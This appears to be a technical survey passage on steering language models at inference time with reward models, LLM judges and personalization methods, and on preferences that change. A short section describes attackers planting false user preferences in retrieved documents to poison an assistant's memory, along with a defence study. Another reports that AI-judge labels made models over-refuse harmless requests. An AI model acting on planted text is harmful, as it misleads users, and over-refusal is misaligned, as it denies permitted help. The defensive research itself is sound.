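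| Evaluator | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, as judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 76.2 | 45.6 | 69.4 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 67.7 | 74.7 |

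The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 76.2 on facts and 74.7 overall, within two points of Claude Opus 4, yet it is small enough to run beside almost any base model with little extra compute. The general judges in the table date from 2025, and their successors probably do better, at least in mathematics.

These percentages are not comparable with the 74.58% for ARGS, because choosing among four answers is harder than choosing between two. If the scores of good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width, an evaluator that ranks 74.58% of pairs correctly picks the best of four answers about 53% of the time. Under the same assumption, one that reaches 84% on four answers would rank about 93% of pairs correctly. Using four answers instead of two explains part of the drop of about 20 points that Malik and colleagues found between the original RewardBench, which uses pairs, and their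 own test.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a useful evaluator. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse models when used for fine-tuning. RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results, the more relevant use here. Malik and colleagues also found that training a reward model for more than one pass through the data can help, contrary to the usual advice.

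### What a program can check

The precise-instruction column contains requests such as answering without the letter "u". The best reward model in the table fails a third of these tests, but a few lines of code can check perfectly whether an answer contains a "u". Wu lists other automatic sources of feedback, including compilers, unit tests for code, and rules that compare a final answer with the correct one.

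Some evaluators work only during training. A program can grade a mathematics answer if it has the answer key, but a user who asks a new question usually doesn't have one. Best-of-N then needs a reward model, a judge or a formal proof that software can verify. Code is easier to evaluate if the user supplies tests, although incorrect code can pass incomplete tests. Evaluators for mathematics and code are therefore abundant for developers who train models on solved problems, but less so for someone steering a model on unsolved ones.

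### How far to trust an LLM judge

An LLM judge needs no training data, only a description of what to look for, but two strong judges can apply the same description differently. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), LLM judges marked whether each answer from two small models refused, warned of danger or advised caution. The researchers had predicted that every pair of judges would agree on at least 85% of answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77%. If each answer has one correct label, one of the two judges is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 11.5%.

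How closely an LLM judge agrees with people depends on what it has to assess. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how chatbots respond when a user disputes what they have said. Two LLM judges each matched about 82% of 320 human labels. Their agreement with people, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.94 and 0.99 on whether the chatbot had apologised, but only 0.52 and 0.40 on what became of the disputed claim. The two human annotators also agreed least on that second question, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be in cases that no evaluator could settle.

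Improving a judge can also bring back the need for labels. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives judges written guidance on how to evaluate answers, and sets aside 500 labelled cases from RewardBench 2 to develop that guidance. This is far fewer than 112,000, but someone still had to establish the right answer in each case.

### Other languages and expert judgement

None of RewardBench 2's six domains is devoted to languages other than English. Malik and colleagues list M-RewardBench, from 2024, as a separate benchmark for multilingual evaluation. A high score on RewardBench 2 is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can judge answers in Thai or Swahili. English preference pairs could be translated cheaply, but a preference about politeness or tone may not hold in the other language.

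The evidence that evaluators are scarce is clearest for expert judgement. In August 2026, the best model on TASTE, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the proposal that experts preferred in 60% of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77%. All the other models they tested were within two standard errors of chance. Fable 5's lead over chance is also narrow, because the standard error with 92 pairs is about five points and the pairs reuse only 50 proposals.

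The human figure is also an estimate. For each proposal in a pair, the researchers drew a score from someone who had not discussed that proposal with the original rater, then checked which proposal scored higher. A more direct comparison, using only pairs in which another researcher had rated both proposals, gave 83% agreement but covered only 50 pairs.

More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. On those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities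 by up to 25 points. A developer could correct for both problems, so the 60% may understate what a carefully designed judge could do.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough to work with, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web. The objection is reasonable, but it implies that good expert labels take even more than an hour per pair.

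Before discussion, the experts agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68%, but only among preferences that the raters held with strong confidence. An analysis of the discussions attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, which more care could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of what matters. More labels would not remove these last two kinds of disagreement, so for questions like these, the shortage of evaluators is partly due to a lack of agreed answers.

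### Matching an evaluator to a base model

A good evaluator may still be unusable with a particular base model. Token-level methods need the base model's next-token probabilities. Those that multiply these probabilities by the evaluator's, such as GenARM, normally also need both models to use the same tokenizer.

Suppose the base model's vocabulary contains "learning" as a single token, while the evaluator's contains only "learn" and "ing". To score "learning", the program must run the evaluator twice and multiply the results. If the evaluator assigns "learn" a probability of 0.5 and then "ing" 0.8, "learning" gets 0.4. The base model may also have "learn" as a separate token, which gets 0.5. That 0.5 covers every word beginning with "learn", including the 0.4 for "learning", so the program can't simply treat the two tokens as competing candidates. Combining predictions byte by byte avoids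 the problem but makes the program more complicated.

An evaluator that reads finished text can use its own tokenizer, but it still needs to have been trained on the kind of answers it judges. Ji and colleagues built a new dataset for Aligner partly because the answers in an existing one, PKU-SafeRLHF, all came from Alpaca-7B. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model used for fine-tuning should descend from the same model as the one being trained, and that results can be significantly worse if it doesn't.

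Matching also has to be repeated as base models improve. Suppose that a reward model catches every obvious error and no subtle ones. If an old base model makes obvious errors in 30% of its answers and subtle errors in 2%, the reward model catches most of its errors. If a newer one makes obvious errors in 2% and subtle errors in 10%, the same reward model misses most of them.

| Base model | Good answers, unsteered | Good answers after removing obvious errors | Share of bad answers caught |
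|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 68% | 97% | 94% |
| New | 88% | 90% | 17% |

In this invented example, the benefit of using the same reward model falls from 29 points to two. A similar drop is likely wherever better models make fewer and less visible mistakes. This weakens one of the main economic arguments for external evaluators, that a developer can train one once and use it with many base models. New labels for subtle errors would also cost more, because annotators have to find those errors.

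### When can anyone learn to choose?

Most theory about inference-time steering starts with a reward model of a given accuracy. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when labelled examples are enough to learn to choose good answers. They assume that every answer is either good or bad. The learner doesn't know the standard that decides this, but it knows a set of possible standards, called the reward class, that includes it.

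For each training prompt, the base model writes several answers, and the learner is told which are good. It must then pick a good answer from k answers to a new prompt. The reward class is learnable if finite numbers of training prompts and answers are enough to make the failure rate arbitrarily small, with probability arbitrarily close to one. These numbers must be enough whichever standard in the class is true, for every distribution of prompts, and for every base model that writes good answers at or above a certain minimum rate.

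Hanneke and colleagues prove that a reward class is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. Given d comparisons, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, there are 2^d ways to choose a winner in every comparison. The class shatters these comparisons if, for each of the 2^d ways, some standard in the class calls all the winners good and all the losers bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d comparisons.

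Suppose every prompt has a formal and a casual answer, and the user always prefers the formal one or always prefers the casual one. The class then contains two standards. It shatters one comparison, because either answer could win, but not two, because neither standard prefers the formal answer to one prompt and the casual answer to another. The dimension is therefore 1, and one labelled comparison is enough to identify the user's taste. If the taste can differ between ten topics, there are 1,024 standards and the dimension is 10. If it can differ arbitrarily across infinitely many prompts, the dimension is infinite. Labels for some prompts then give no information about the others, so no amount of data is enough.

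Choosing a good answer can be much easier than scoring every answer correctly. Suppose that a cautious answer is always good, while a bold one is good for some prompts and bad for others, with no pattern. Nobody could learn to score bold answers. But the alignment dimension is 0, because the cautious answer is good under every possible standard, and the learner needs no labels. It picks the cautious answer if the base model has written one. Otherwise it picks the bold one, which must be good as long as the samples include at least one good answer.

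### From the theorem to a number of labels

When the dimension is finite, the learning procedure trains a model to compare two answers, then uses it to compare every pair of candidates and picks the one with the most wins. Suppose B of the candidates are bad, and the model always prefers a good answer to a bad one. Each good answer then wins at least B times, and each bad one at most B − 1 times, since it can beat only the other bad ones. The answer with the most wins is therefore good, however the model ranks two good answers or two bad ones.

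If the base model writes a good answer at least 10% of the time and the target failure rate is 5%, the theorem asks for 37 candidates per prompt. The number of training prompts it requires grows in proportion to

k² · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε

leaving out logarithmic factors, where ε is the acceptable failure rate and δ is the probability that training goes wrong. With k = 37, ε = δ = 0.05 and d = 1, this comes to about 110,000 prompts before an unknown constant. In the example of formal and casual answers, one label was enough, so the bound can be extremely loose.

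Whether the dimension is finite or infinite also matters less in practice than it may appear. A class with M standards has a dimension of at most log₂ M. A reward model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(128 billion) functions, so the dimension of everything it could learn is at most 128 billion. The theorem therefore never rules out a particular neural network. Developers need to know how many labels are enough, and the theory doesn't yet provide a useful estimate for realistic preferences.

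The theorem also makes demanding assumptions, namely that the labels contain no errors, that the true standard belongs to the class, and that training and use involve the same base model and the same kinds of prompts. It doesn't cover ordinary preference pairs with graded quality, which Hanneke and colleagues leave to future work. They show that learning a yes-or-no reward function first and then choosing with it can fail even when the tournament works, but they leave open whether this also happens with reward functions that give graded scores, as real reward models do.

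### Labels from AI models

The obvious remedy for expensive labels is to have a language model produce them. Wu cites a 2023 comparison in which training with AI feedback worked about as well as training with human feedback. Much of the evidence in earlier sections also comes from evaluators trained on AI labels. However, Wu warns that automated feedback may be less general and less well aligned with what people want.

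The harm done by errors in AI labels depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and the AI labeller reports the opposite of a person's choice in a random 20% of cases. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead in reward shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.05, but A still ranks first, and more labels make that ranking more certain. If the labeller always prefers the longer answer, and B is longer, B wins every label. More labels then only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model, and best-of-N will select long answers.

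*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) shows how a labeller's tendencies reach the finished model. The researchers labelled 443 pairs of answers with fixed rules and then with an AI judge, which reversed 93 of the labels (21%). They trained the same model five times on each set of labels. The models trained on the judge's labels refused harmless requests 5.1 percentage points more often. The experiment involved fine-tuning rather than steering, and the rules aren't necessarily right where the judge disagreed with them.

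AI labels are also least reliable on the tasks where developers need them most. Models judge well on everyday English requests, but good reward models for those already exist. On research proposals, where one usable pair takes an hour of expert time, most of the models tested on TASTE had accuracy indistinguishable from chance.

A sensible compromise is to let a model label most of the data and have people check a random sample. If the true rate of disagreement is 21%, a sample of 100 pairs measures it with a standard error of about four percentage points. Sorting the disagreements by length, tone or topic can then reveal a systematic bias before an evaluator learns it. Checking 100 pairs takes crowd workers between three and four hours at two minutes per pair. At the rate of the TASTE study, it takes experts about 100 hours, and they would have to discuss their ratings first, because their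 initial judgements agreed too rarely to serve as a check.

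## Preferences that differ between users and change over time

Even perfectly accurate labels record the preferences of particular people at a particular time. Suppose 60% of the people who labelled a reward model's training data preferred short answers and 40% preferred long ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, short answers score log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. If the base model writes short and long answers equally often, steering at β = 0.1 makes 98% of answers short, although 40% of users want long ones. If 60% of users later want long answers, steering with the same reward model still makes 98% of answers short. Users would then get the length they want less often than from the unsteered base model.

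### The staleness argument

One reason for steering a frozen model instead of fine-tuning it was that the steering can change with each request. But a trained evaluator's weights hold the preferences in its training data, just as a fine-tuned model's do. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem by making the right reward depend on the user's current state. A score based on an earlier state then ranks answers by preferences the user no longer has. A smaller β does more harm in this case because it brings the output closer to the outdated target.

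The reply is that some evaluators keep the preference separate from the rest of what they have learned. GenARM and PARM, for example, take a weight for each known preference, and a user can change those weights at once. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, build the separation into the formula for the reward:

r = w₁ · f₁ + w₂ · f₂ + …

The features f describe qualities of the text so far and a possible next token, such as how expert or informative the text is. The weights w describe how much the user wants each feature. When the user's preference changes, only w has to change.

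This works only for preferences that the features can express. Suppose a user starts learning English and wants answers without idioms. If no feature distinguishes idiomatic from plain text, no choice of w will help, and someone has to collect new preference pairs and retrain the evaluator. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward lost when the system serves a new preference with what it learned for earlier ones. The bound grows in proportion to the distance between the new weights and the nearest earlier ones, and the proof assumes the old features can express the new preference.

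### Personalized RewardBench

Most reward models have no weights for individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they predict what a particular person wants, using 2,830 questions from different users about the arts, personal development and society. Each question comes with a rubric of about five things that the user wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to follow the rubric and another to avoid it. One rubric includes communication with a supervisor. The answer that follows it encourages a structured conversation, while the other gives narrowly technical advice.

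Human raters gave the first kind of answer 4.8 to 4.9 out of five for following the rubric, and the second kind, which avoids the rubric, about 1.5. Both kinds scored well on general quality, but the second scored lower on every general measure. Its helpfulness ratings, for example, were 4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the first. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the pairs differ only in personal fit is therefore not quite right.

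The table shows how often some of the evaluators chose the answer that follows the rubric. Guessing would give 50%.

| Evaluator | Arts | Personal development | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.1, as judge | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, as judge | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the rubric | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

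The evaluators in the first four rows received no information about the user, so their results show how well a general idea of a good answer matches one person's preferences. The best of them reached 75.94%, the highest accuracy in the whole test. Some of this accuracy may come from style, since a simple classifier that looked only at function words, such as "the" and "of", reached 61% to 65%.

The last row suggests that the hard part is finding out what the user wants, since judging is easy once the rubric is known. However, this result is weaker than it looks because Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the answers from the same rubrics. Real systems rarely have a rubric, though they may have a record of the user's past posts. Adding those posts to the reward model's input lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy, and often improved on it, by training a separate model to turn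 the posts into a predicted rubric first.

They also tested whether a high score on the benchmark predicts good best-of-N results. Six reward models each chose the best of 16 answers from a small Qwen model, and an LLM judge scored the chosen answers against the rubrics. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and best-of-16 results was 0.26. That is higher than the 0.09 for two earlier personalised test sets, but with six models a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest accuracy but the second-best best-of-16 result, and without it the correlation would be 0.70. The claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts practical performance therefore has little support so far.

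### Describing a preference in words

PAD needs only a description from the user, such as "expert and concise", rather than examples. An 8-billion-parameter model turns the description into weights on a set of features. The model first learns the features with the weights held fixed, then learns the weights for different descriptions with the features frozen. During decoding, PAD chooses tokens as ARGS does, using the weighted sum of the features as the reward.

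Chen and colleagues trained PAD on data about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. When PAD was applied to one of these preferences at a time, GPT-4 rated its answers above the base model's in 84% of comparisons on one dataset and 80% on another. Stating the preference in the prompt, which needs no extra model, gave 78% and 75%. PAD took two to three times as long as ordinary decoding and needed 17 gigabytes of additional memory.

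PAD also beat prompting on all eight combinations of three new dimensions (expert or elementary, informative or concise, creative or factual). This is encouraging evidence that it can follow preferences it wasn't trained on. But an informative answer is probably close to a helpful one, so the test doesn't show whether PAD works for preferences far from its training data.

### Asking the user to compare answers

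People can often recognise an answer they like without being able to describe it. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, propose UserAlign, which finds a good answer through a short series of comparisons:

1. The base model writes 20 different answers, and another model represents each as a list of numbers.
2. The program considers every set of weights on those numbers that the user might have.
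3. It shows the user the answer that currently looks best, together with the rival that could beat it by the most under some remaining set of weights.
4. It discards all the weights that contradict the user's choice.
5. It stops once no rival could be much better.

Suppose each meal suggestion has two scores from −1 to 1, one for how spicy it is and one for how plant-based it is. If a user prefers a spicy meat curry (1, −1) to a mild vegetable soup (−1, 1), their weight on spiciness must be at least as large as their weight on plant-based ingredients. This one choice rules out half of the possible tastes. The program learns this quickly because it treats every choice as free of error, so one careless click can rule out the user's real taste.

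Pădurean and colleagues tested the method with 960 people. When participants followed their own tastes in food, the selected answer beat the base model's default answer 79.2% of the time after five comparisons and 85.8% after ten. With randomly chosen pairs, the rates were 73.3% and 76.7%. For images, with a pool of 40 candidates, the method's advantage over random pairs was smaller than the margin of error after both 10 and 20 comparisons.

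UserAlign's main disadvantage is that it starts again with every question. A user reads five to ten pairs of answers to get one good one, which is fewer than the 19 comparisons a simple knockout among 20 answers would take. The method may suit an important decision, such as choosing a holiday, but hardly anyone would make that many comparisons for every message.

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retains what it learns about each user in a small reward network, which guides token choice much as ARGS does. In every round, T-POP writes two answers. One follows the current estimate of the user's taste, and the other also favours tokens whose reward is uncertain, so that the user's choice between them is informative. It then trains the network on all the user's choices so far. Scores rose steeply during the first 20 comparisons and peaked after 40 to 60.

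GPT-4o simulated users who each wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers, preferences that are easy to put into words. On average, T-POP beat the unsteered model 94.2% of the time, while stating the preference in the prompt did so 88.6% of the time. For conciseness, both averaged 87.9%, so T-POP's dozens of comparisons did no better by this measure than asking for a concise answer.

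A test with deliberately wrong feedback also casts doubt on how much the network learned from the user's choices. The reward score was 0.656 with correct feedback and 0.451 with an untrained network. Reversing a random half of the choices left almost no information about the user, but the score was still 0.610. About three quarters of the improvement over the untrained network therefore seems to have come from something other than the user's choices.

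These methods assume that the user's preferences don't change. Pădurean and colleagues limit their claim to short sessions, and *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026), which uses comparisons to choose among a fixed set of personas, also assumes stable preferences over short interactions. Qu and colleagues leave long-term change to future work. T-POP's training gives all choices equal weight, so after 40 choices in favour of short answers, a user who now wants long ones might need about 40 more to bring the estimate back to neutral. Discarding the old choices would be faster, but the program would need a way to detect that they were out of date.

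### Reading the user's history

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies personalization without asking users any questions. It first measures how much a perfect selector could gain from best-of-N. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 64 candidates for each prompt in nine datasets, including headlines, tweets and reviews by real people. The paper measures success by ROUGE-L, which reflects word overlap with what the user had written. General reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters captured less than 12% of the possible gain on eight datasets and at most 23% on the ninth.

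No selector could capture all of that possible gain, because the candidate that best matches the user's wording among 64 does so partly by luck. ROUGE-L and BLEU, two measures of overlap, agreed on the best candidate in only 12% to 37% of cases.

Their solution is a factorised ranking model that scores answers using internal vectors the base model has already computed while writing. It takes the last vector from each of the question, the user's profile and the answer, and passes all three through a small network to get a score. The ranker has between 1 million and 30 million parameters and trains on 64 candidates per prompt, labelled by their overlap with the user's own text.

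The ranker beat all four general reward models on every dataset. It recovered 45% to 94% of the improvement from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the same data, and scoring was about 10,000 times faster. For each request, it used three or six items from the user's history, or a short written summary. Results were generally better for users with longer histories, but users with the shortest histories still kept most of the benefit.

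Because the history is part of the input, new items can change the scores without retraining. But the ranker needs access to the base model's internal vectors, so it can't steer a closed model, and a new base model requires a new ranker. Overlap with a user's writing is also an imperfect measure of what that user wants to read, since someone who writes long, rambling reviews may prefer to read short ones.

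### How often preferences change

All of these methods depend on detecting when an old preference no longer applies. Li and colleagues measured how often that happens by surveying 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale and described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks. They also rated six preferences that the experience might affect, then rated the same six again in the next survey. The study collected 83,024 ratings.

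The researchers had all six ratings from both surveys for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). If events are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one of four will change the preferences related to it.

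The figure depends heavily on how large a change in rating must be to count. A two-point threshold raises it to 45.7%, and a four-point threshold lowers it to 6.6%. Some ratings would also have changed without any event, and the estimate leaves out events that participants cancelled or delayed, which could have served as a comparison. The sample was also unusual, since nearly all participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

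### Can models notice a change?

Li and colleagues used these estimates to simulate 360 users, each with six months of conversation averaging about 163,000 tokens. A life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five of a user's related preferences. The user mentions the event but doesn't say what they now prefer, though later conversations may reveal it. Each question offers five possible replies to the user, each suited to a different preference. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old one.

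One simulated user, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia, asks for comfort after a breakup and says that stories and imagery help. Several life events later, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a boost of confidence the night before a radio debate, the right reply gives her three steps for the next day. The outdated reply follows her earlier preference and tells her a story about walking to City Hall.

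The benchmark has 4,245 such questions. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can be this low because the researchers kept only the 9.4% of candidate questions that five models all answered wrongly without the conversation history.

When the models answered wrongly, they chose the reply that matched the user's outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average. An even spread over the four wrong replies would give 25%, and all 25 models exceeded that. A small excess is unsurprising, since the old preference is often the only wrong option the user ever expressed. Most of the excess comes from questions generated with OpenAI's o3, which make up under a quarter of the benchmark. The average rate was 38.2% on those questions, and 25.7% and 24.6% on questions from the other two generators.

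Results from the whole benchmark are better evidence that models have trouble with changing preferences. Every model was less accurate when a preference had changed, and the average difference was similar for questions from all three generators. But the overall difference was only 2.7 points, with 25.1% accuracy on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. Failure to notice changes is therefore only part of the difficulty, because the models were also bad at working out preferences that had stayed the same.

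The clearest evidence about change comes from a smaller test of two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. The models were given either the full history or only the relevant conversations, and the test then added one sentence in which the user states the new preference.

| Input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
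| Relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing irrelevant text didn't help, so the history's length was not the main obstacle. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points, and a paraphrase that didn't name the new preference worked almost as well. People seem to find the inference easier. Given the old preference and the conversation about the life event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases.

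Searching the history for relevant passages gave worse results than using the full history. On questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and 42.2% with ten passages found by keyword search. The search found the conversation about the life event in 18.5% of cases, compared with 22.1% for passages chosen at random. A conversation about a new job may never mention how the user likes to receive advice, so it may share few words with a question about advice.

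Evaluators with adjustable weights only partly solve the problem of steering a model toward changing preferences. The system can change the weights instantly, but it often lacks evidence that the user's preferences have changed. Asking a short question, such as "Do you still like answers in the form of stories?", could provide that evidence with very little effort.

### Updating on selected examples

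The text a user writes over time is another source of evidence about their preferences. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives each user a low-rank adapter inside the language model and updates it as new text arrives. This is a form of fine-tuning, but a personal evaluator must also select which new examples to learn from.

Kim and Kim looked at the histories of 100 researchers who wrote abstracts and 100 customers who wrote reviews, each divided into five periods. The meaning of the reviews shifted 4.1 times as much from the first period to the last as it did between random parts of the same person's history. For the distribution of star ratings, the ratio was 2.7. Kim and Kim don't attribute all of this to changing preferences, since a customer may simply have bought different things.

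SPRInG gives each new example the score

S = −log( p_adapter / p_base ) + α · log p_base

where p_adapter and p_base are the probabilities of the user's text with and without the current adapter, with each log-probability averaged over the tokens. The first term is high when the adapter doesn't help to predict the text, which suggests something new about the user. The second is low for gibberish, which both versions find unlikely.

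Here are three invented examples with α = 0.1. A familiar kind of review has an average log-probability of −1.5 with the adapter and −2.0 without it, so it scores −0.7. A review in a new style, with averages of −2.3 and −2.0, scores 0.1. A garbled review, with averages of −8.5 and −8.0, scores −0.3. SPRInG trains on the highest-scoring examples and stores those that remain hard to predict, so it can look them up later.

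On review writing, this gave 18% higher ROUGE-L than retrieving passages from the user's history without an adapter. Training on selected examples worked 8% better than training on everything. But the score doesn't really distinguish a lasting change from a passing one. A well-written review of a one-off gift for a nephew looks as new as the first review after a change of taste.

### Real changes and planted ones

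A statement about a user's preferences can be misleading, sometimes because someone else wrote it. Suppose an assistant has recorded that an engineer likes detailed technical explanations, and six weeks later reads that the engineer now wants short summaries without code. The engineer may have become a manager, may want brevity only in morning meetings, or may be joking after a long answer. An attacker may also have hidden the sentence in a document the assistant retrieved. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tries to tell these cases apart.

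They first prove a limit on simple rules that look only at where a statement came from and how long ago the assistant last saw support for the old preference. For any such rule, against the worst attacker,

share of planted changes accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

where δ measures how different planted and real changes look on those two features, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If an attacker can imitate real changes perfectly, δ is 0, and a rule that accepts 80% of real changes must also accept at least 80% of planted ones. Asking the user avoids this limit because it brings in new information.

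CAPTURE uses the whole interaction history to choose among six actions: keep the old preference, add a new one, restrict a preference to one setting, replace it, quarantine the new claim or ask the user. A quarantined claim has no effect on answers, and the system deletes it after about two weeks unless further evidence supports it. CAPTURE asks the user when it is too uncertain about the right action, at most about once in twelve interactions. Its confidence in a preference also fades over time, at a speed that depends on the kind of preference. At the basic rates, confidence halves in 69 days for a stable preference and in 1.4 days for a goal for the current session.

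The table gives results from 480 simulated test episodes.

| Method | Real changes followed | Planted preferences that affected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Trust only certain sources | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% |

An attacker who had CAPTURE's weights and adapted the attack to them succeeded 24.7% of the time, slightly more often than against the rule about sources. In the ordinary test, about half of the successful attacks involved users who had pasted an attacker's text into the conversation themselves. Much of CAPTURE's advantage comes from its training labels. Another system trained on the same labels beat an assistant that didn't personalise in 69.3% of comparisons, while CAPTURE beat it in 71.5%. The other system also let through 4.4 percentage points more of the planted preferences than CAPTURE did.

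### What has to be redone

Once a system knows that a preference has really changed, the remaining work depends on where the evaluator stores it.

| Evaluator | Where the preference is stored | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | The reward model's weights | New preference pairs and retraining, then a new choice of N or β |
| GenARM, PARM | Trained dimensions and a weight for each | New weights for a known dimension; new pairs and training for any other |
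| PAD | A written description | A new description, or retraining if the features can't express it |
| UserAlign | Nowhere | Nothing extra, as every question already takes 5 to 10 comparisons |
| T-POP | A small network for each user | About 20 new comparisons, with the old ones discarded |
| Factorised ranking | The user's history | New history items, with outdated ones removed |
| Aligner | The aligner's weights | New corrections and retraining; an instruction may be enough for a small shift |
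| Learned prompt | Readable text | An edit by hand, or another search with a suitable judge |
| LLM judge | A written description | A new description |

Retraining a shared evaluator is worthwhile only if the preferences of many users change in the same direction. When one person's preferences change, it is more practical to use an evaluator that takes a description or history of the user as input, because a correction to that text takes effect with the next answer. The user can also read the text to see what information about them the system is using, which they can't do when preferences are stored in weights.

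## Steering without an external evaluator

A written preference can also steer the base model without a reward model, aligner or judge. At each position, the program runs the base model twice, once with the preference in the prompt and once without it, and compares the next-token probabilities. If including the preference makes a token more likely, the program uses the increase as evidence that the token suits the preference and raises its probability further.

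### The reward inside a prompt

Let p_c be the base model's probability with the preference prompt and p its probability without it. The reward for a token is log(p_c/p), and tilting the prompted model by this reward gives

q(token) ∝ p_c(token) · ( p_c(token) / p(token) )^(1/β)

Suppose a user wants playful answers, and the token "Well" has a probability of 0.4 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. The ratio is 2, so at β = 1 the token's weight doubles to 0.8 before renormalising. The table also includes one token that the prompt doesn't affect and one that it makes less likely.

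| | "Well" | "The" | "According" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| With the prompt | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Steered, β = 1 | 60% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| Steered, β = 0.5 | 75.8% | 23.7% | 0.5% |

The method makes the strength of a prompt adjustable through β, and it is equivalent to ordinary prompting when β is very large. Unlike the ratio in proxy-tuning, this ratio needs no fine-tuned model, because both probabilities come from the same frozen model. It also needs no labels.

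By Bayes' rule, the ratio is also the factor by which seeing the token multiplies the probability that the prompt was there, provided the model's two sets of probabilities are consistent with each other. The method therefore favours tokens that would help a reader guess the instruction. These are often the tokens the user wants, but a row of exclamation marks would also help a reader guess "be playful".

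### Linear Alignment and OPAD

*Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) uses the comparison to replace both training and human feedback. The method approximates the value of a next-token distribution as linear near the model's current prediction, then takes a single step in the direction that improves it most. It can't compute that direction without a reward model, so it uses the difference that the preference prompt makes to the prediction.

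A linear approximation is good only for small changes. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* that Linear Alignment therefore requires a subtle preference prompt. In one of their examples, about alcohol in Ireland, the answer steered by Linear Alignment repeats the same sentence about addiction until it reaches the length limit.

Their own method, OPAD, starts from a different argument. The ideal steered distribution would match what people want, but without preference data a program can't measure how far away that is. OPAD instead moves the prompted distribution away from the unprompted one. Zhu and colleagues argue that this serves the same purpose under three conditions:

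1. The unprompted model is far from what people want.
2. The preference prompt, which they call a principle, agrees with what people want.
3. The unprompted model could also write anything that the prompted model might write.

The argument can fail even if all three conditions hold. Suppose people want a formal answer 80% of the time, the unprompted model writes one 20% of the time, and the prompted model writes one 60% of the time. Moving from 60% to 80% is an improvement. But the KL divergence from the unprompted model keeps growing after that, from 0.83 at 80% to 1.61 at 100%, where the model never writes the casual answers that people want a fifth of the time. OPAD's β limits how far the output moves, but the method includes no way to determine where to stop. Zhu and colleagues also concede that the first condition may not hold for general helpfulness, which instruction-tuned models have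 already learned.

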